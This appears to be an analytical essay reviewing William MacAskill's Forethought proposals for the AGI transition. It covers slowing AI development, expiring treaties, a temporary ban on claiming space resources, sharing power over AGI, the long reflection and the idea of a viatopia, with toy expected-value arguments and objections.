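A slower transition to AGI would postpone many irreversible decisions at once, including who controls the strongest systems and how governments treat digital minds. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill describes several ways to slow the transition. A country with a clear lead could require human approval at each stage of AI research. It could also refuse to pool its companies' chips, since pooling them would quickly triple the computing power available for the largest training runs. Countries could agree to limit how many chips or power stations they build each year.

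One objection is that if the United States slowed down, China would be tempted to overtake it before anyone noticed, and vice versa. Software progress is especially hard to police, because researchers can improve an algorithm without building anything an inspector could see. MacAskill replies that realistic spying would expose cheating fairly soon, so the two countries would face the same choice repeatedly and could respond to each breach. He also thinks neither leadership would welcome an economy that doubled every six months, since people in power rarely want to risk a new world order.

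He suggests that China might even let the United States go first in return for credible promises to share power and benefits and to respect Chinese sovereignty. He thinks the United States would gain too, because a guaranteed 80% of an enormous prize is much better than an 80% chance of all of it and a 20% chance of nothing. This seems optimistic, because China would have to trust promises that the United States could break at little risk once it had superintelligence.

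Delay would also mean more deaths. Roughly 60 million people die every year, so if advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, about half a million more people would die for each month of delay. Many people who want AI to cure diseases quickly will oppose a slowdown for this reason, and others will suspect that a short pause is the start of a long one. A commenter on MacAskill's idea of an extendable one-month pause warned that people who want fast progress would see the flexibility its supporters value as a slippery slope, which could make even the first month harder to win. OpenAI's 11-day pause in 2026 showed that a company can stop briefly, but it didn't show that competing governments would.

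### Agreements that expire

Where governments can't avoid a decision, they could at least make it temporary. A reauthorisation clause ends a law or treaty after a set period unless its makers renew it. Thomas Jefferson wanted something like this for every law. He told James Madison that the earth belongs to the living and that each constitution naturally expires after 19 years. Forethought's essay adds that the period could be defined by the amount of computing done since the law began, since AI systems might do centuries' worth of thinking in a year.

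The best precedent it offers is Intelsat, an international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members began with interim agreements and started to negotiate permanent ones after five years, which came into force four years later. Other countries joined more readily because the first terms, which favoured the United States, were temporary.

Trying an order can be better than waiting if switching later loses little value. Suppose people adopt order A at once, learn what it is worth by living under it, and can then switch to order B, losing *s* in value. Half the time they keep an order worth 100, and half the time they switch and end up with 60 − *s*, so the average is 80 − *s*/2. This is more than the 75 they would get by waiting if *s* is below 10. The calculation leaves out any harm they suffer under a bad order before they switch.

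The rights of AI systems show how large that omission can be. If digital minds could vote and came to outnumber humans, a clause ending their rights after 20 years would need their approval. Denying them rights for 20 years is easier to reverse, but if they can suffer, their suffering in those years can't be undone. Their owners would also grow used to the profits. MacAskill thinks AI rights are one of the clearest cases for temporary commitments, because nobody yet knows the right answer. He is right that nobody knows, but there may be no neutral temporary rule to adopt.

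He also acknowledges that everyone might spend vast resources competing for influence whenever an agreement came up for renewal. Expiry dates make promises less reassuring, too. A Chinese government that gave up its chance to lead in AI would want a guarantee of sovereignty that lasted much longer than 19 years. So the deal that would slow AGI may need a lasting commitment, which reauthorisation clauses rule out.

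### A temporary ban on claiming space

A ban on claiming resources in space would leave open who owns nearly everything that humanity could ever use. It would also stop one country or company from turning a brief technological lead into permanent dominance by capturing the Sun's energy, which is about a billion times what reaches the Earth. Forethought's essay gives the example of a rule that nobody may harness most of the Sun's output, or claim most of the accessible star systems, this century. Governments could agree that the limits apply only once AI begins to accelerate its own development, or once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. A simpler version would add one clause to a future space treaty, requiring international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system.

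Delaying claims on other stars would probably sacrifice less than any other way of keeping an important option open. People alive now would lose very little, because almost none of them has any use for another star. If civilisation could last a billion years and its value accrued evenly, a century's delay would lose about one ten-millionth of the total. The default without a delay is also poor, because whoever takes resources first is likely to keep them.

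Companies that hope to mine asteroids would probably object to a ban on expansion into space that covered more than distant stars. A US law passed in 2015 already lets Americans own and sell what they extract in space. The larger obstacle is lack of interest, because the officials who would negotiate a ban think rapid expansion is extremely unlikely in the next few decades. MacAskill expects they might have only a few years between changing their minds and the start of settlement.

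*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* argues that treaties written now could be worse than ones written later with the help of superintelligent advisers, and doubts that anyone can predict the effects of such measures. This is a strong argument against dividing up the galaxies today. It has less force against a short clause that forbids claims until there is an agreement, because the clause leaves the terms of that agreement to later, better-advised negotiators. But if one country could block every later agreement, even the short clause might last much longer than its drafters wanted.

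### Sharing power over AGI

If several groups share control of the first AGI systems, more moral views survive long enough for their holders to argue and trade with one another. The United States and its allies could build AGI jointly, or one country could build it while spreading authority among several companies and branches of government. Forethought's essay points out that the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan make essential parts of the chip supply chain. Those parts are slow to replicate, so such countries will have bargaining power during the early stages of rapid AI progress. They could strengthen it by building more chip factories and data centres.

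Sharing power makes a slowdown harder, because slowing down is simplest when one project has a commanding lead. With more participants, there are more who could defect, and helping other countries catch up could feed an arms race. People who worry most about AI takeover therefore sometimes prefer a single project. MacAskill's compromise is to have one leading country or coalition with power divided inside it. That division would have to survive enormous pressure.

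He also presents an argument against his own preference. In the toy model that multiplies five independent factors, the average future scores about 3%. If one decision-maker determines all five factors, so that they are always equal, the average rises to 1/6, or about 17%. Each factor's own average is unchanged, but a single decision-maker is more likely to get all five right at once, and also more likely to get all five wrong.

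This advantage is easily lost. If the kind of person who ends up ruling alone can never score above 0.72 on any factor, the average is 0.36 instead of 0.5. The expected value then falls back to about 3%, which eliminates the advantage. Given how past autocrats behaved, a drop of that size doesn't seem pessimistic. MacAskill finds the argument intriguing but would treat it with caution for the same reason.

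### The long reflection and viatopia

Ord and MacAskill have both promoted a more ambitious form of waiting, the "long reflection", in which humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe, then work out what a good future would be before doing anything irreversible. Humanity would leave nearly every large question open during this period, including the settlement of space and the design of new minds.

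Writing a constitution for life after AGI might not take long. MacAskill imagines that the country leading in AI invites representatives of the whole world to spend a month on it. If a month proved too short, they could adopt a temporary constitution for a year and meet again. They might finish within months with AI advisers, but they might need thousands of years if they insisted on thinking everything through themselves.

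Hanson objects that a power strong enough to make everyone wait could also make its own values permanent. People might also reflect badly. In the example of orders A and B, a verdict on A has to be right more than 62.5% of the time for waiting to be worthwhile, and a society whose advisers all shared a bias might not manage that. A reader of MacAskill's work objected to the word "we" in such plans, arguing that if humanity were capable of a productive discussion about where to go, it would already have had one. That conclusion is hasty, because people have never had such capable advisers or such a pressing reason. But supporters of the long reflection haven't yet explained who would take part and how they would settle disagreements.

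MacAskill now prefers the broader idea of a viatopia, which Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines as a society that is on course for a near-best future but hasn't reached it, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. He contrasts it with utopianism, which aims at a particular ideal society, and with solving urgent problems one at a time. Most past utopias look dreadful to later generations, and solving problems one at a time gives people no way to decide whether to speed AI up for its benefits or slow it down for the sake of wisdom.

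The philosopher John Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill's provisional list for a viatopia begins with similar goods for whole societies, including material abundance, scientific knowledge, very low catastrophic risk and the ability to avoid war. It also includes open debate in which better arguments tend to win. Candidates for a viatopia include the long reflection and Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which communities pursue different ideals and their members are free to leave.

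*What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, the Forethought newsletter version, defines a viatopia in a note as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. This is a demanding threshold, because MacAskill puts the expected value of a surviving future at 5% to 10% of the best, so prospects would have to become at least five times better. A grim society could qualify if it had excellent institutions for correcting its mistakes, and a pleasant society that had stopped asking questions might not. Nobody could check directly whether a society had met the threshold, so the list of goods is more useful in practice than the definition.

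### Keeping options open by rule

MacAskill's list for a viatopia includes keeping a wide variety of futures possible and making the structures that do this stable enough that they "cannot be easily overturned". These aims are in tension, because to stop anyone from locking in one future, a society needs rules that hold against everyone who would gain by breaking them.

Temporary rules don't remove the difficulty. If a ban on claiming star systems comes up for renewal every 20 years, with a 90% chance of renewal each time, it has only about a 35% chance of surviving ten renewals. Once it lapses, settlers can make claims that nobody will ever undo, so opponents of the ban have to win only one vote. Extending the rules step by step is also risky. Jacob Watts, commenting on MacAskill's constitutional convention, observed that a series of ever longer interim constitutions looks like a gradual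 slide into lock-in.

A partial answer is to judge a rule by what it fixes. A lasting ban on permanent territorial claims would lock in the ban itself but leave it much less certain who will eventually use the stars, and for what. The ban still wouldn't be neutral, because it would decide the question against any group that believed it had a sacred duty to settle the galaxy. Its enforcers might also find reasons to widen their mandate.

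If engineers can build an AGI that faithfully enforces a constitution for a million years, they can presumably also build one that enforces a narrow rule, such as a ban on permanent claims, until a fixed date and lets a broad majority amend it. The founders would still have to choose the size of that majority. If half the voters could lift the ban, one bad election might end it, but if lifting it took 95% of them, it would be effectively permanent.

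Another reader of the viatopia essay proposed never settling the largest questions, so that even societies in the distant future would treat their answers as provisional. That would guard against mistaking a narrow vision for the final truth, but waiting continues to lose value even after it stops producing new information. In the example of the two orders, each round of waiting reduces value by 5 and the information adds 20, so four rounds would cancel the gain.
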